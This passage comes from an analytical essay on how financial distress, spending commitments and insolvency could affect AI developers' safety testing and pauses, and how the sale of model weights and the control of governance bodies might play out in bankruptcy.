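A developer that needed money could spend less on safety or release models sooner. Cutting safety research would not save much. Stopping all of it would free only about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing. An earlier release can bring in revenue at once, so financial pressure is more likely to affect how long a developer tests its models.

Limited liability makes this temptation stronger for a weak company, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose that releasing a model without further testing earns an extra $2 billion but has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, for which the developer would be liable. The table compares two developers with no debt.

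| $ billion | Strong developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it tests the model first | 200 | 10 |
| Value after an early release without an accident | 202 | 12 |
| Value after an early release with an accident | 102 | 0 |
| Average value after an early release | 197 | 11.4 |

The strong developer loses $3 billion on average by releasing early, so it should test first. The weak one gains $1.4 billion on average, because other people bear most of the damage. But an accident that caused $10 trillion of damage would bankrupt any developer, so even the richest company has less reason to be careful about the worst risks than society would want.

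There is little direct evidence from AI developers. Amodei's memo about Gulf money concerned Anthropic's ownership, not its testing, and Zhipu kept using outside security testers despite heavy losses. The reasons to expect a financially distressed developer to cut corners on safety therefore come mainly from theory and other industries. They are strong enough to justify taking the risk seriously, but not to estimate its size.

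### Would a shortage of money make AI safer?

Developers have to pay for chips to run experiments, so a shortage of money would slow them down. If every developer lost funding at once, researchers and governments would have more time to prepare for powerful AI.

The failure of a single developer would have a much smaller effect, because its staff, customers and chips would probably move to its rivals. In the textbook model of a spending contest described earlier, if one of the four companies drops out, total spending falls only from $75 billion to $67 billion, and each remaining company spends more.

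A slowdown caused by a lack of money is worse for safety than one that developers choose. A developer that chooses to slow down can move people and chips into safety research, while one that has run out of money may have to cut both. Safety groups outside the companies could also lose funding, as they did when FTX collapsed. After a crash, lenders might sell seized chips cheaply, which would make it easier for a less careful developer to catch up.

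### Does ample money help?

Having enough money lets a developer delay a model, but it does not remove the wish to stay ahead of rivals. Anthropic has enough money to delay a model for months without threatening its survival, and OpenAI could afford to give up GPT-6.1 Astra. Yet METR found that Anthropic was speeding up in the same autumn that Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of commitments, and some suppliers will pay it more only if it keeps expanding. Now that it is listed, investors also compare its results with forecasts every quarter. If Madsen's findings apply to AI, a quarter in which Anthropic was about to narrowly miss its forecast could pose a greater risk to safety than a disastrous one.

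Commitments to pay for chips would matter less if a developer could use the chips for something else during a pause. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical slowdown in which research to make models more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing, while 51 percent serves customers. In late 2026 Anthropic's customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so moving chips from research to serving customers could have raised its revenue until rivals had better models and customers began to leave.

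Money therefore lets developers afford a delay of weeks or months, but the commitments that come with it make a pause of several years much harder. Anyone who wants developers to be able to pause that long has more reason to worry about their contracts than their cash holdings.

### If a developer became insolvent

An insolvent developer's most valuable asset might be its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and can often retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

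A struggling developer would probably look for a stronger partner before it went bankrupt. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own models, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license those models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the most likely buyers of a larger developer because they have the money, the chips and experience running its models. But competition regulators might object, and CFIUS could review a purchase by a foreign buyer.

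If the developer went bankrupt, a lender with a claim on all its assets might be able to take the weights or force a sale. The lenders to the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic have a claim on the chips, which is much less dangerous. If no lender had a claim on all the developer's assets, the bankruptcy estate would try to get the best price for creditors, as FTX's estate did.

Other companies may already have rights to the models. An October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, and American bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep using technology after the owner goes bankrupt.

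Selling a bankrupt AI developer's model weights would be riskier than selling FTX's shares in Anthropic. The developer's estate could sell copies to several buyers, and a dishonest employee could keep one. The weights would also lose value quickly as rivals released better models, so creditors would want a fast sale, which would leave little time to check the buyer's security.

If a bankrupt AI developer's assets were sold, its safety promises would probably not bind the buyer. A developer's safety policy is usually a public statement rather than a contract, and someone who buys assets from a bankrupt company can generally avoid taking on most of its obligations. Since 2005, American bankruptcy law has required the court to appoint someone to examine the sale if a company wants to sell customers' data in a way that breaks its privacy policy. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt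 in 2025, the buyer agreed to honour its privacy policy. No similar rule covers promises about AI safety, though a judge could approve a sale on the condition that the buyer accepts them.

Safety laws would offer some protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. But it applies to companies that train frontier models, so a buyer that only ran a model someone else had trained might not have to comply.

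Insolvency could also take power away from the bodies meant to protect a developer's mission. A court can approve a plan that cancels a company's existing shares and gives new ones to its creditors. Such a plan could end the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors, even though outside shareholders cannot abolish the trust. The OpenAI Foundation could lose control of OpenAI in the same way.

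The US government might step in to prevent this. Its past rescues and investments have given it very different amounts of control. In 2009 it put about $50 billion into General Motors, received about 61 percent of the company and pushed out its chief executive. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

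Officials could make a rescue conditional on better security and outside testing, but they could also demand faster development or military access. CBS News reports that President Trump has dismissed worries that AI could endanger humanity as a "hoax", so his administration might be no more cautious an owner than private investors. The government would also have a financial interest in a company it regulates, as the Chinese government does with Zhipu and DeepSeek.

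A government rescue is far from certain. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would take the place of any that failed. Even if customers found another supplier, the government would still have to decide who could buy the failed company's weights.
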